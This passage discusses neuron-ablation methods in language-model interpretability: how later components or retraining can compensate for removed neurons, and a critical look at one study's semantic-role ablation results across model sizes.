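If a backup takes over, the model can perform the function in a second place, so naming only the first place describes the function's location incompletely. If instead a cancellation ends or rescaling enlarges the vector, there may be no second copy, and the ablated neurons could be the only source of the information even though removing them does little damage.

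Holding all later components at their normal values during the ablation prevents them from compensating. This works for components that act directly on the output, but not for early neurons, which act mainly through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect. A neuron that tells a later layer whether a noun is singular or plural would look useless if that layer were held fixed.

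These studies measure compensation on facts, names, truth judgments and general text, mostly for whole layers or attention heads, so the 70 percent figure should not be used to adjust a result for 50 tense neurons.

### Training the model again

A model can also recover through further training. In *BERT Busters*, for example, removing two outlier dimensions did far less harm before fine-tuning than after it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed important neurons from models that label names of people, places and organizations, then retrained the models. Other neurons learned a mixture of their old concepts and the removed ones. The retraining thus partly determines where a concept is located afterward.

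Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, applied this kind of test to semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text and selected up to 20 MLP neurons per layer that seemed to respond to particular roles. They set the weights of these neurons to zero, fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and scored the answers for each role by F1. The table gives the change in percentage points after removing the neurons for that role, by the number of parameters in the transformer layers:

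| Role | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (who acted) | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every model size, while agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones. The evidence is weak, because each value comes from a single fine-tuning run. The time scores are all multiples of about 2.4 points, as they would be if 41 questions were marked right or wrong, so the losses may amount to one or two answers. The scores were also very low before ablation, and in the two smallest models the location score was already zero and could not fall.

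The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia used a different procedure, with five runs per model. The language model was kept fixed, and only a small layer on top was trained to answer the questions. The neurons were then zeroed without further training. Removing agent neurons lowered the score for agents by 9.4 points in the small GPT-2 and by 0.8 in the medium one. In Pythia, it lowered the score by 8.3 points in the model with 70 million parameters and raised it by 0.5 in the one with 410 million, a change within the variation between runs. Removing random neurons made almost no difference.

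The effect of agent neurons therefore seems to shrink as models grow. Larger models may distribute the role more widely, but the method may also remove too small a share of their neurons. In Griffiths and Musolesi's own models, 20 neurons are 4 percent of an MLP layer in the smallest model and 0.7 percent in the largest.

### Retraining a model and retraining a probe

Retraining the model, unlike retraining a probe, changes the remaining neurons. A high score after the model is retrained therefore shows that the network can learn to compensate for the missing neurons, but not that the remaining neurons already contained the information.

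Suppose only neurons 7 and 300 in a layer encode tense, and a researcher zeroes both. A new probe trained on the other neurons would predict tense no better than chance. But the model still receives the words "supports" and "supported" as input, and further training could change neuron 12 so that it responds differently to them. The model's recovery would not show whether neuron 12 encoded tense before the ablation, and it would be consistent with tense having been localized in neurons 7 and 300.

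If a model doesn't recover after retraining, the result is more informative when the model does recover from losing the same number of random neurons. The ablated neurons are then hard to replace, at least with that amount of training. The researcher also has to keep the ablated neurons at zero throughout retraining, which could otherwise restore them.

Griffiths and Musolesi make a similar distinction between neurons a model needs in order to learn a role and neurons it needs in order to use one. They tested learning on their own models and tested use on GPT-2 and Pythia, so their results do not show how much any one model recovers through training. Measuring that would require zeroing one set of neurons in one model and scoring the role before and after further training.
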